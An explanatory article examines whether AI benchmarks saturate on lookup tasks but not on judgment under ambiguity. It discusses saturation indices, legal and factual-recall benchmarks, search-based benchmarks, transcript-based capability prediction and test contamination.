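# Why AI benchmarks saturate on lookup tasks but not on judgment under ambiguity

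## Lookup questions, judgment questions and the claim about them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models. An answer key lists the response that earns credit for each item, and a grader, which may be a person, a short program or another AI model, compares the model's response with the key. Most of the models tested are large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. Developers publish benchmark results when they release a model, and buyers, regulators and forecasters use them to judge what the model can do. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, considers these "standardized tests" for AI badly broken but repairable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

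A benchmark is used to measure a broader ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and treated each one as a task and a metric that together represent a "phenomenon". In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the key. The items are a sample from a much larger set of possible problems, and a carelessly chosen sample can give a misleading picture of the ability.

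The headline score is the number a developer or leaderboard reports for a whole benchmark, usually an average over all its items, so a model that gets 870 of 1,000 items right scores 87%. People use this score to judge both how well the model did on the benchmark's items and how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, separates the two. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's items even when the evidence is too weak to say that they differ on the wider population.

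People call a benchmark saturated when the best models all score near the top. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) set the threshold at 80% and found that 27 benchmarks had passed it and 25 had not. Most of those 25 dated from 2025. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. It calls a benchmark saturated only if the scores no longer reliably separate the best models and are also close to the highest the benchmark allows. If only the first condition holds, it calls the benchmark stagnated. By this test, a benchmark on which the five best models all score between 96% and 97% is probably saturated, while one on which they all score between 54% and 55% is stagnated. If the three best models score 82%, 88% and 93%, the benchmark has passed the 80% threshold but may still rank them reliably.

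Akhtar and colleagues rated 29 of 60 widely used text benchmarks as highly saturated, using an index that compares the spread of the top scores with their likely error. A benchmark can be rated this way when its top scores are close together but low, so the 29 could include benchmarks on which every model does poorly.

### Two questions about one contract

Suppose a company hires a builder to put up a warehouse. The contract names a completion date, lets either side end the agreement on 60 days' written notice, and excuses "reasonable" delay. The builder finishes five weeks late. Someone could ask an AI model how much notice a party must give to end the contract, and whether the delay was reasonable.

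To answer the notice question, the model has to find the termination clause and report the right number from it. The contract may run to a hundred pages and the clause may be oddly worded, but the answer is there. This is a lookup task, meaning that the answer is fixed and a model can recall it from training or find it in a document or database. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark based on this kind of work. Law students, with experienced lawyers checking them, went through 510 contracts and highlighted 41 types of clause, such as the effective date, the renewal term and the governing law. A model has to highlight the same passages.

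The grader marks answers mechanically. It divides the number of distinct words that the experts' passage and the model's passage share by the number of distinct words that appear in either, and accepts the answer if the result is at least 0.5. If the experts highlighted 20 distinct words and the model returned 24, with 16 in common, the overlap is 16 out of 28, or 0.57, so the answer is accepted.

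The delay question has no clause to highlight. Law students learn to break a legal problem into four stages (issue, rule, application, conclusion), and *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) locates the difficulty in choosing the right rule and applying it to the facts. Here the facts might include bad weather, a late steel delivery, the buyer's losses and what is usual in the trade. Some of them support excusing the builder and some don't. Others are missing, and statutes cannot establish whether the steel really came late. A judge who finds all this unclear still has to rule. This is a judgment task, which requires weighing incomplete or conflicting considerations where no source states the answer. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude such work from their benchmark, distinguishing finding clauses from "counseling", in which a senior lawyer advises a client on risk based on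 the client's industry, priorities and risk tolerance.

Legal theorists describe the same contrast as one between rules and standards. A speed limit of 45 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to take reasonable care is a standard. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, including how many weeks late a construction project may finish. These questions have no correct number, so the researchers compared the models' answers with those of 500 participants. They asked about half of the participants for the reasonable amount and the rest for the ideal amount, and asked each model every question twenty times.

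On the construction delay, three statistical tests found no significant difference between the models and the people. This is evidence against the idea that judgment is out of reach, though weaker evidence than a high score would be. It means the models' answers were similar to people's on a one-line question with no facts attached. On 23 of the 25 questions, the two sets of answers differed significantly, mostly by moderate amounts, and the models' answers tended to vary less than people's. Asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home, nearly every model answered 24 hours, as if the standard were a rule. On how long the government may detain an immigrant before removal, the median model answer was 90 days and the median human answer was 10.

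*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports a small experiment with a Polish legal qualifying exam, and its results fit the usual claim that models do better on lookup than on judgment. GPT-4.1 was more than 97% accurate at extracting dates, parties and procedural steps, but scored 37 out of 100 for writing a full decision. That was the best score of the three models, but still a fail. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so the size of this gap is out of date.

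Ambiguity is separate from judgment. A question is ambiguous when, as worded, it has more than one reasonable answer. "How long a delay is reasonable?" is ambiguous until someone says what the builder was building and what went wrong. But a lookup question can be ambiguous too. If the contract gives the buyer 30 days' notice and the builder 60, the text contains two good answers to "What is the notice period?"

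### Five properties that the contrast runs together

The delay question differs from the notice question in at least five ways. No source states its answer, it leaves out facts the model needs, and experts might well disagree about it. A person rather than a program has to mark the answer, and a good answer takes longer and is harder to produce. If a model does well on notice periods and badly on delays, any of these differences could be the reason.

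Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) drew part of this distinction early on in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*. They argued that legal information-processing is comparatively easy to evaluate because it usually has a clear correct answer and the input contains the relevant information. Drafting a court filing has no clear correct answer, since reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. They also noted that the boundary is not always clear. Redacting confidential passages before handing over documents can require judgment, even though it looks like clerical work. In one US case, the parties fought over how much to redact until the court ordered one side to restore the relevant text.

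Other examples pull the properties apart more cleanly.

| Question | Does a source state the answer? | Is the question complete? | Do experts agree? | Can a program mark it? | Is it long or hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period in a contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Obscure date or name | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely | Hard from memory |
| Formal proof of a new theorem | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often both |
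| Whether a delay was reasonable | No | Rarely | Often not | No | Varies |
| Outcome of a pending appeal | Not yet | Yes | Often not | After the ruling | Hard |

Lookup questions can be hard when the facts are obscure. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes the benchmark of that name, which has 1,000 short questions on topics such as politics, science and sport. Typical answers are dates, people, numbers and places. Its makers picked questions that were difficult for the models of the day. Each answer is already written down somewhere, and a grader model only has to check whether the response contains it. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, since superseded, scored 76.4% on similar closed-book questions in a separate Google factuality benchmark. It scored 83.8% on a different set of questions in the same benchmark,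 with web search allowed.

A long formal proof is neither a lookup task nor a judgment task in the sense used here. Nobody can look up the proof of an open conjecture, and finding one may take years, but a proof-checking program can confirm each step without anyone's judgment. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) classes formal proofs with arithmetic and fully specified code as "fully verifiable", because the input determines what counts as a correct output. A benchmark that groups such proofs with contract disputes under "reasoning" mixes two very different kinds of task.

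Majumdar's other two classes help to separate incomplete questions from disputed ones. A medical diagnosis may be uncertain only because nobody has run the right test. Majumdar calls such tasks "ideally verifiable" because more information would in principle resolve the uncertainty. Creative writing is "unverifiable" because a reader could know everything about the commission and still prefer a different poem. The classes are less distinct in practice, since doctors with the same test results do disagree. The distinction still matters for anyone trying to raise a score, because a search or a follow-up question can supply missing facts but won't settle a difference of taste.

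People can also agree where no source states an answer. After Patel and colleagues trimmed outliers from the reasonableness survey, at least half of the human respondents gave the same figure for how many data breaches a technology company may reasonably have in a year. The respondents were members of the public, not experts, but their answers show that people applying a standard do not always disagree.

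Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed relied at least partly on exact matching, and 40.7% used nothing else, so the benchmarks people quote are weighted heavily towards questions with one short right answer. The marking method alone can also change the score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) did worse on messier tasks, and that their measured performance dropped substantially when their work was scored holistically instead of by an algorithm.

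Task length alone seems to do little to prevent saturation. Many of METR's tasks take a skilled person hours, yet METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded collection as nearly saturated and in need of longer tasks.

### Two readings of the claim

The usual claim that AI benchmarks saturate on lookup tasks but not on judgment under ambiguity can be read in two ways. On the score reading, the best models still score well below perfect on judgment tasks. On the separation reading, judgment benchmarks still distinguish good models from better ones after lookup benchmarks no longer do. People conflate the two readings because, on a typical lookup benchmark, scores become high and stop distinguishing models at the same time.

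High scores and bunched models don't always go together. Majumdar compared top scores with the bunching of models, using Akhtar and colleagues' index. The mathematics benchmarks with heavy bunching all had nearly perfect top scores. Most of the writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, but the leading models were heavily bunched on all but one of them. For writing, then, the claim that judgment benchmarks don't saturate looks right if saturation means near-maximum scores, but wrong if it means that the leading models are hard to separate. By contrast, SimpleQA, a lookup benchmark, had high scores but less bunching.

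Majumdar takes the low plateau in writing as a sign of subjectivity that no model can overcome. That may be correct, but the comparison cannot establish it. Akhtar and colleagues list other causes of a plateau, including noisy evaluation, benchmarks that are too insensitive, and limits of current models that later ones may overcome. Coarse marking can also cause one. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored released runs from eight agent benchmarks and traced much of the apparent saturation to the measurement. On ALE-Bench, the contest score separates the top ten entries, but they tie when graded by whether they match the median human. Nearly half the runs beat that human.

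The most recent evidence for the score reading comes from METR. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on evaluations of public models in November 2026, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes press coverage of the results. Models kept improving quickly on some tasks, but were weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. That result is far from saturation, but every model has zero useful designs, so the count can't rank them. A finer scale might show differences between the failures.

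Which reading holds affects whether headline scores are inflated and whether the choice of categories changes the conclusion. If a benchmark has 80 lookup items and 20 judgment items, a model that gets 95% of the lookup items and 50% of the judgment items scores 86% overall, which is a poor guide for a law firm that wants help with judgment work. The categories matter because a researcher who counts long proofs as judgment will find a different gap from one who does not.

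What a forecaster should infer from a low judgment score depends on its cause. If models lack the skill, the score may rise with the next model, as lookup scores did. But if the score is low because experts disagree about the answer key, the highest possible score is below 100%, and a better model may score about the same.

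## How saturation is measured and what predicts it

Both readings of the claim depend on when the best models count as bunched. A two-point gap between first and fifth place on a benchmark may reflect a difference in ability or just luck with the particular questions. Akhtar and colleagues built an index to measure how hard the top models are to separate. They call a benchmark saturated only if its top scores are both inseparable and near the ceiling.

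### From five scores to one index

The calculation uses the highest and fifth-highest scores on a public leaderboard, s₁ and s₅, and estimates how much the gap between them could vary by chance. If a model gets a fraction s of the items right, each item can be treated as a coin toss that succeeds with probability s and has variance s(1 − s). This binomial variance peaks at 0.25 when the model gets half the items right and shrinks towards zero as the score nears 0% or 100%. The textbook standard error of a score is √(s(1 − s)/n), where n is the number of items. For the gap between two models, the numerator is the sum of their variances.

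Akhtar and colleagues change one thing in the textbook formula. In place of the number of items, n, they use an effective test size of n^0.5, the square root of n, so a benchmark with 400 items counts as if it had 20. They do this to keep test size from having too strong an effect on the result. The full calculation is:

- Standard error of the gap: SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^0.5]
- Normalised range: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
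- Saturation index: S = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the gap's standard error. S converts R to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two scores are equal. S is 0.37 when the gap equals one standard error and about 0.02 when it equals two. The five bins for S are very low (under 0.01), low (0.01 to 0.3), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), high (0.7 to 0.9) and very high (0.9 and above).

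Suppose two benchmarks have 400 items each. The best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on one benchmark, and they score 46% and 44% on the other.

| Top and fifth score | Standard error | R | S | S if all 400 items count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% and 90% | 0.090 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 46% and 44% | 0.157 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

The gap is two points on both benchmarks, but the index is higher for the one where every model fails more than half the items. This is because binomial variance is about three times as large near 45% as near 91%. A two-point gap in the middle of the scale is therefore weaker evidence of a real difference, and the models score as more tightly bunched on the index.

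The formula has no term for the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score instead, so one has to look at the scores themselves to tell saturation from stagnation. In their examples, the top five models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and S was 0.92. On LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions to keep them out of training data, S was 0.99 but the leading models scored about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues describe it as stagnated. Stagnation can end. In their conference slides, they give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, where models were stuck at similar scores until a new kind of model pulled ahead.

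S depends heavily on the choice of effective test size. If all 400 items count, S for the benchmark with scores of 92% and 90% falls from 0.95 to 0.38, or from very high to moderate. The same change would lower S for MATH-500, which models have nearly solved, from 0.92 to about 0.14, in the low bin. LiveBench, where models are stuck at 79%, would drop from 0.99 to about 0.70, on the edge of the high bin. A larger error estimate than the textbook one is defensible, since the textbook formula ignores the noise from leaderboards' different prompts and settings. But a smaller one may also be justified, because the formula treats the two models' results as independent even though both answered the same questions. If they tend to fail on the same hard items, the gap between their scores varies less than the formula implies.

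The top models can also be statistically indistinguishable when the index is low. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-level academic questions, the top five models' scores spanned 11.4 points. R was 1.23 and S was 0.22, which is in the low bin. By the usual 95% test, which Akhtar and colleagues also state, two scores are distinguishable only if R is at least 1.96, which corresponds to an S of about 0.02 or less. Even these models would therefore count as statistically indistinguishable. S is safer to use for roughly ordering benchmarks than for judging any one of them.

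### What goes with a high index

Akhtar and colleagues drew most of their 60 benchmarks from 61 reports that AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Of the 190 benchmarks used in those reports, they kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring and a usable leaderboard, then added others to fill gaps. Of the 29 benchmarks with high or very high saturation, 14 were in the very high bin.

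Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers put all the properties into one statistical model. The effect of age was modest, with 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers keep optimising for a fixed benchmark until the leading models converge, but they say they cannot establish this from their data.

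Leaderboards for older benchmarks may also get fewer new entries. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* found that once a developer's models score highly on a benchmark, the developer tends to use it less, or not at all, for later models. For example, *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores on MATH-500 or on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. If nobody adds new models to a leaderboard, its top five stay the same, and so does the index. The same paper warns against inferring saturation from a missing score, because a developer may leave out a benchmark to save money or to make the model look better.

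The link with test size is partly built into the formula. If the earlier benchmark with scores of 92% and 90% had 10,000 items instead of 400, S would fall from 0.95 to 0.78, although the scores would be the same. The finding is still useful because a larger test can detect smaller differences, but it does not mean that large benchmarks are harder for models to master.

Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Public benchmarks were about as saturated as private ones, whose answers the makers keep hidden, but only four of the 60 were private, so this comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Closed-ended benchmarks, such as multiple-choice tests, also showed no meaningful difference from open-ended ones. That comparison is better balanced, with 28 closed-ended and 31 open-ended benchmarks of similar age. Benchmarks in several languages looked less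 saturated than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age, but the crowdsourced ones were older overall, and the researchers could not fully separate the effect of authorship from that of age.

The study recorded each benchmark's age, size, format, languages, metric and method of construction, but not whether its questions require looking up a fact or weighing considerations. Answer format is a poor substitute for this distinction. MATH-500, for example, counts as open-ended because the model writes out its answer, even though every problem has one correct result.

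Akhtar and colleagues also excluded benchmarks with ambiguous scoring, which underrepresents judgment tasks, and they note that their error formula does not suit scores awarded by a judge. Their study therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim that benchmarks saturate on lookup tasks but not on judgment. It does count against the popular belief that a benchmark stays useful for longer if models have to write free-form answers.

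### Sorting benchmarks by type of task

Two other surveys do sort benchmarks by what they test. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* covers 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used in their own reports up to August 2025, and measures saturation with a fixed threshold of 80% instead of an index. Most of the benchmarks above the threshold tested commonsense and logic, mathematics, general knowledge or reading comprehension. Few of the benchmarks on programming had passed it, and few in a mixed group covering safety, tool use and following instructions.

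This pattern does not match the line between lookup and judgment. A program can mark most programming tasks by running the code, and many mathematics problems have answers that nobody can look up. The age of a benchmark explains the pattern better. Of the 25 benchmarks still below 80%, 15 dated from 2025, eight dated from 2024, and the other two were older tests of video understanding. The survey calls it highly plausible that many of the 25 will also pass the threshold within one or two years.

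A threshold and an index can also give different results for the same benchmark. LiveBench's leading models score about 79%, so it would just miss the threshold, even though its index is almost at the maximum. The threshold applies to the score reading of saturation, and the index applies to the separation reading.

Majumdar examined both how high the top scores were and how closely they bunched, and found that the leading models bunched near perfect scores in mathematics but mostly well below them in writing. The data for code, mathematics and question answering came from Akhtar and colleagues' collection. For writing, Majumdar gathered the top five scores on seven benchmarks and applied the same formula. Majumdar attributes the low plateau in writing to taste, and supports this with a theorem that a model's reliability is limited by how much information its input contains about the right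 output.

There are only seven benchmarks, and three of them (Longform Creative Writing, BuzzBench and Spiral-Bench) come from one suite, EQ-Bench 3. If that suite's grading compresses scores, it could affect nearly half the evidence. All seven are also about writing, and the regrouping has no category for the different kind of judgment a lawyer uses to decide whether a delay was reasonable or a doctor uses to choose between two treatments.

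The formula also uses the binomial variance, which is correct for items that a model gets either right or wrong, but not for graded items, such as a story marked 7 out of 10. For scores between 0 and 1 with a given average, variance is largest when every score is 0 or 1, so the formula tends to exaggerate the error of graded scores and therefore the bunching.

If the first and fifth models average 80% and 76% on a writing benchmark with 100 prompts, the binomial formula gives an S of 0.95. But if each model's marks vary by only about 10 points from prompt to prompt, S is 0.45, which is moderate. Mid-range scores also push the index up. On a 100-prompt benchmark with a top score of 70%, the fifth model would have to trail by about 13 points for the index to fall below the high bin. The way the index is calculated may therefore explain some of the bunching in writing, but it doesn't explain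 the low top scores.

Lookup benchmarks can also get stuck below a perfect score. In Majumdar's comparison, Natural Questions and QuAC, whose answers are passages in Wikipedia articles, showed high saturation with top scores well below perfect. One possible cause is ambiguity, since Majumdar describes both as more ambiguous than SimpleQA, and a search query like those in Natural Questions can have several reasonable answers when the answer key lists only some of them. Another possible cause is out-of-date leaderboards, since both benchmarks are several years old.

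Automated scoring can mark correct answers wrong. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, which found that the tests for many frequently failed tasks rejected working solutions. A plateau below 100% is therefore weak evidence of a limit on judgment until someone has checked the answer key or tests.

The evidence supports only a weak form of the score reading. Top scores are lower in writing than in mathematics, and the distortion of the index does not affect that comparison, but it is based on a handful of writing benchmarks and provides little evidence about professional judgment. Nothing in these surveys currently supports the separation reading. If judgment benchmarks continued to rank models after lookup benchmarks had stopped, writing should show less bunching than SimpleQA, but in Majumdar's comparison it mostly shows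 more. Better error estimates might reduce or even reverse that difference.

### What is left in the items that models have solved

Models that get the same items right have identical scores on those items, but they may have solved them in different ways. One model may have tried four wrong approaches before reaching an answer that another found directly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether such differences can predict how models will do on harder items.

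The researchers simulated saturation with past models. They divided model releases into half-year periods and used each period's models as references for predicting the abilities of the next period's models, the targets. An item counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all got it right. The researchers measured every model's ability on the remaining, harder items and treated these estimates as the true values. They used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together. The prediction methods received none of the targets' work on the harder items. They received only transcripts (the full record of a model's reasoning, messages and use of tools) from saturated items that the model had solved correctly, so counting right answers could not improve their predictions.

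The main test covered 16 target models from late 2025 and early 2026 in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, with seven or eight reference models for each period. The best method was pairwise judging, in which an AI model compares two transcripts and decides which shows more ability. Its mean squared error was 0.26, against 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores, so a typical prediction missed by about half a unit on the ability scale instead of about 1.2 units. Scoring transcripts one at a time (1.01) and using simple features such as length and style (0.86) were not significantly better than the baseline overall.

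| Subject | Baseline error | Pairwise judging error |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |

The improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity, where the model works through many steps and uses tools. The 5.3-fold figure may also overstate how much the transcripts add, because the baseline is easy to beat. It assigns every new model the average ability of the previous period's models, although new models are usually better. A forecaster who assumed the usual rate of improvement would probably beat it.

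Still, the transcripts contained useful information. When the researchers removed the models' reasoning, the error of pairwise judging rose from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. Removing tool use raised it from 0.20 to 0.79 in cybersecurity but made no difference in coding. Companies often hide the reasoning of their best models, but even with the reasoning hidden for every model, pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six closed models the researchers tested in coding, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

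These results weaken the inference that models with tied scores are equally capable. At least in coding and cybersecurity, the same items can still be used to recover some of the differences between models that a saturated score no longer shows. The study did not include judgment tasks. All its measures of ability came from benchmarks with checkable answers, and on a writing task it would be harder even to decide which transcripts count as correctly solved.

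Pairwise judging also failed when a new type of model appeared. The first targets trained to reason at length before answering appeared in early 2025, while the reference models were of the older type. In mathematics, the method had a mean squared error of 0.24 for the three ordinary targets and 6.20 for the five reasoning models, whose ability it underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. A forecaster who relied on it would have missed a large jump in mathematical ability. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge reduced the error only to 3.37. Pairwise judging failed to improve on the baseline in four of ten earlier and later periods in mathematics and science.

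## Why lookup tasks reach the ceiling, and which ones do not

A model can score highly on a lookup benchmark because it learned the facts in training, was given the right document in the prompt, searched the web, or was trained on leaked test questions. A model that searches well should also do well on new questions, but one that memorised leaked answers won't. Each of these causes has its own weaknesses, which explain why models score close to full marks on some lookup benchmarks but not others.

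### One question answered three ways

One of the 1,000 short factual questions in SimpleQA Verified is "From which university did David Hibbett receive his Bachelor of Arts degree?" The answer is the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Hibbett is a biologist, and an academic's biography usually mentions several universities.

A model without tools has to answer from memory. It picks up facts during pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. It tends to retain facts that many documents repeat and lose those that appear in only a few. If it has not retained where Hibbett earned his first degree, it may name the university where he teaches, or just a likely one, and the wrong answer will sound as confident as the right one.

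If the user pastes in Hibbett's CV, the model hardly needs to rely on memory. It can still misread the CV, for example by naming the university where he got his doctorate rather than his first degree. The CV may also leave out the first degree, and the user has to find the CV first.

With web search, the model has to find the page itself. It must choose to search rather than answer from memory, then write a query, pick a result and decide when to stop. It may find a page about a different David Hibbett, or two pages that disagree. It can also misread the right page, just as it could misread the CV.

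Majumdar gives a formula that separates missing facts from differences of taste. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone sees the question, and I(X;Y) is the part of it that the question removes. The highest reliability any model can reach is R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y). The shortfall is 1 − R* = δr + δu, where δr comes from missing facts and δu from taste. If there are 10 bits of uncertainty and the question removes 8, R* is 0.8. For a factual question, a document can supply the other 2 bits.

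This works well for questions that leave something out, such as which David Hibbett the user means, but less well for facts the model has not stored. Once it is clear who Hibbett is, the question has one right answer whether or not the model has stored it, so R* is already 1. The document then supplies the missing fact without changing the ceiling.

### Recall without tools

OpenAI built the original SimpleQA to test memory alone. Human annotators wrote its 4,326 questions, each of which needed a single answer that would not change over time (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). For instance, they could ask which city Barack and Michelle Obama met in, but not just where they met. A second annotator answered each question independently, and the researchers kept it only if the two answers matched. They also required at least one of four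 responses from OpenAI's models to be wrong.

The best model at the time, o1-preview, answered 42.7% of SimpleQA questions correctly. GPT-4o got 38.2% and the smaller GPT-4o mini 8.6%, which fits the idea that larger models store more rare facts. Scores have risen a good deal since then. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 54.5% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

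Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% when answering from memory in Google's FACTS suite. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) checked that Wikipedia contains the answer to each of the suite's 2,104 recall questions. Developers almost certainly train on Wikipedia, so a model that misses one of these questions has probably seen the answer and failed to retain it.

The way researchers select questions keeps these scores low. Cheng and colleagues tried their candidate questions on five models with publicly available weights and kept only those that all five got wrong. A model could score 76% on the remaining questions and still recall common facts almost perfectly. TriviaQA, an older and easier set of factual questions, was saturated by 2024, according to Wei and colleagues.

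Refusals can lower a recall score too. When Epoch AI gave models the SimpleQA Verified questions without other instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has told models that there is no penalty for guessing, and they now decline less than 1% on average.

Even so, a test of pure lookup on hard facts could be far from saturated in late October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the AA-Omniscience v1.1 knowledge test with 58% of answers correct, ten points more than Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 3 Pro had earlier scored 76.4% on FACTS, but the two tests use different questions, so the lower score doesn't mean that recall has got worse.

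### A document in the prompt

When a question has a short answer, a model can usually find it if given the right documents. One version of BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, supplies search results along with each question. LLM Stats' *BrowseComp Long Context 128k* lists GPT-5.2 at 92.0% on this version. On the ordinary version, where the model has to do the searching, the more powerful GPT-5.2 Pro scored 77.9%, according to the leaderboard site Steel.dev. The two versions may not use exactly the same questions, but the gap suggests that finding the pages was harder than reading them.

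Models used to do poorly on very long prompts. In the MRCR test, a model has to pick out one of eight similar passages in a long conversation. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra on prompts of 512,000 to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). On prompts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%.

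Models did much worse when the answer had to be long. In the grounding part of FACTS, the model has to summarise, rewrite or answer questions about a document of up to 32,000 tokens, using only that document. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 74.2%. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, and OpenAI's o3 scored only 36.2%, although it scored 74.8% on the search part.

Response length is a plausible explanation. If a response makes 20 statements, each with a 98.5% chance of being supported by the document, and a single unsupported statement fails the response, it passes only 74% of the time. A lack of judgment is an unlikely explanation, because Cheng and colleagues told the question writers to avoid tasks that needed expert knowledge, logical reasoning or interpretation of what an author meant.

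### Searching for the answer

Search helps most when a single page states the answer. Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google cleaned up OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark to make *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). The best model they tested got 55.3% right without tools, while models with tools were nearly perfect. They therefore recommend the benchmark only for testing memory.

Early models gained much less from search when they had to combine several facts. To make some of the 1,884 search questions in FACTS, Cheng and colleagues replaced a name with a description, so that "the birthplace of John Lennon" might become "the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse". The Gemini models available at the time got 30% of these questions right without search and 38% with it. Another question asks for the sum of three boxers' birth years, so one wrong year makes the answer wrong. Gemini 3 Pro later scored 83.8% on the full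 set, making an average of 3.4 searches per question.

BrowseComp was meant to be harder still. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains that people wrote its 1,266 questions to be hard to solve but to have short, easily checked answers. The makers confirmed that neither ChatGPT, with or without browsing, nor an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research, a system for long web searches, could solve them.

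The best score on Steel.dev's table rose from 77.9% in December 2025 to 92.2% by July 2026. Much of the improvement seems to come from longer and better organised searches. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% with several agents working together, a result that Steel.dev mentions but does not rank. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 69.0% or 78.6% depending on how it handled old material when its prompt filled up. In September 2026 AREX-2, a fairly small model that could take up to 1,500 steps, reached 84.0%, above the best score of the previous December. Short, checkable answers also make it easy for developers to train models on similar questions.

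OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, tested four models with different search providers and search budgets. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, reaching 89.0% with the largest budget (25 turns). Anthropic reported 90.8% for the same model with a budget of ten million tokens, a difference within OpenRouter's margin of error.

Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index, S, differs greatly across these benchmarks. The values here come from applying their formula to the published scores.

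| Benchmark | Help available | Top score | Fifth score | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS recall, December 2025 | None | 76.4% | 55.8% | 0.01 |
| FACTS search, December 2025 | Web search | 83.8% | 74.5% | 0.32 |
| BrowseComp, October 2026 | Web search, often very long | 92.2% | 90.4% | 0.93 |

BrowseComp is now saturated or very nearly so. Even if all 1,266 questions count towards its effective size, the gap between first and fifth place is 1.6 standard errors, below the 1.96 needed to tell two scores apart. The entries also used different tools and budgets, so a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that one model is better.

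The recall part of FACTS, by contrast, separated the leading models of late 2025 very well, though its scores are a year old and newer models may be closer together. The table is evidence against the simple version of the claim, that lookup benchmarks saturate because their answers are fixed. All three benchmarks have fixed answers, but only one saturated, and on that one a model can make up for poor memory by searching for longer.

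### Leaked test questions

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions and answers end up in a model's training data. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 283 benchmarks and lists the inflated scores that result from contamination as one of three major problems.

On a recall benchmark, contamination is easy to confuse with the ability being tested. A model is supposed to have learned about the biologist Hibbett's degree from a biography. If it has also seen the benchmark question and its answer, it will get that question right without knowing any more about other biologists. If a model would get 60% of the questions right without leaks, and a random fifth of the questions leak, it will also get a fifth of the remaining 40% right, raising its score to 68%.

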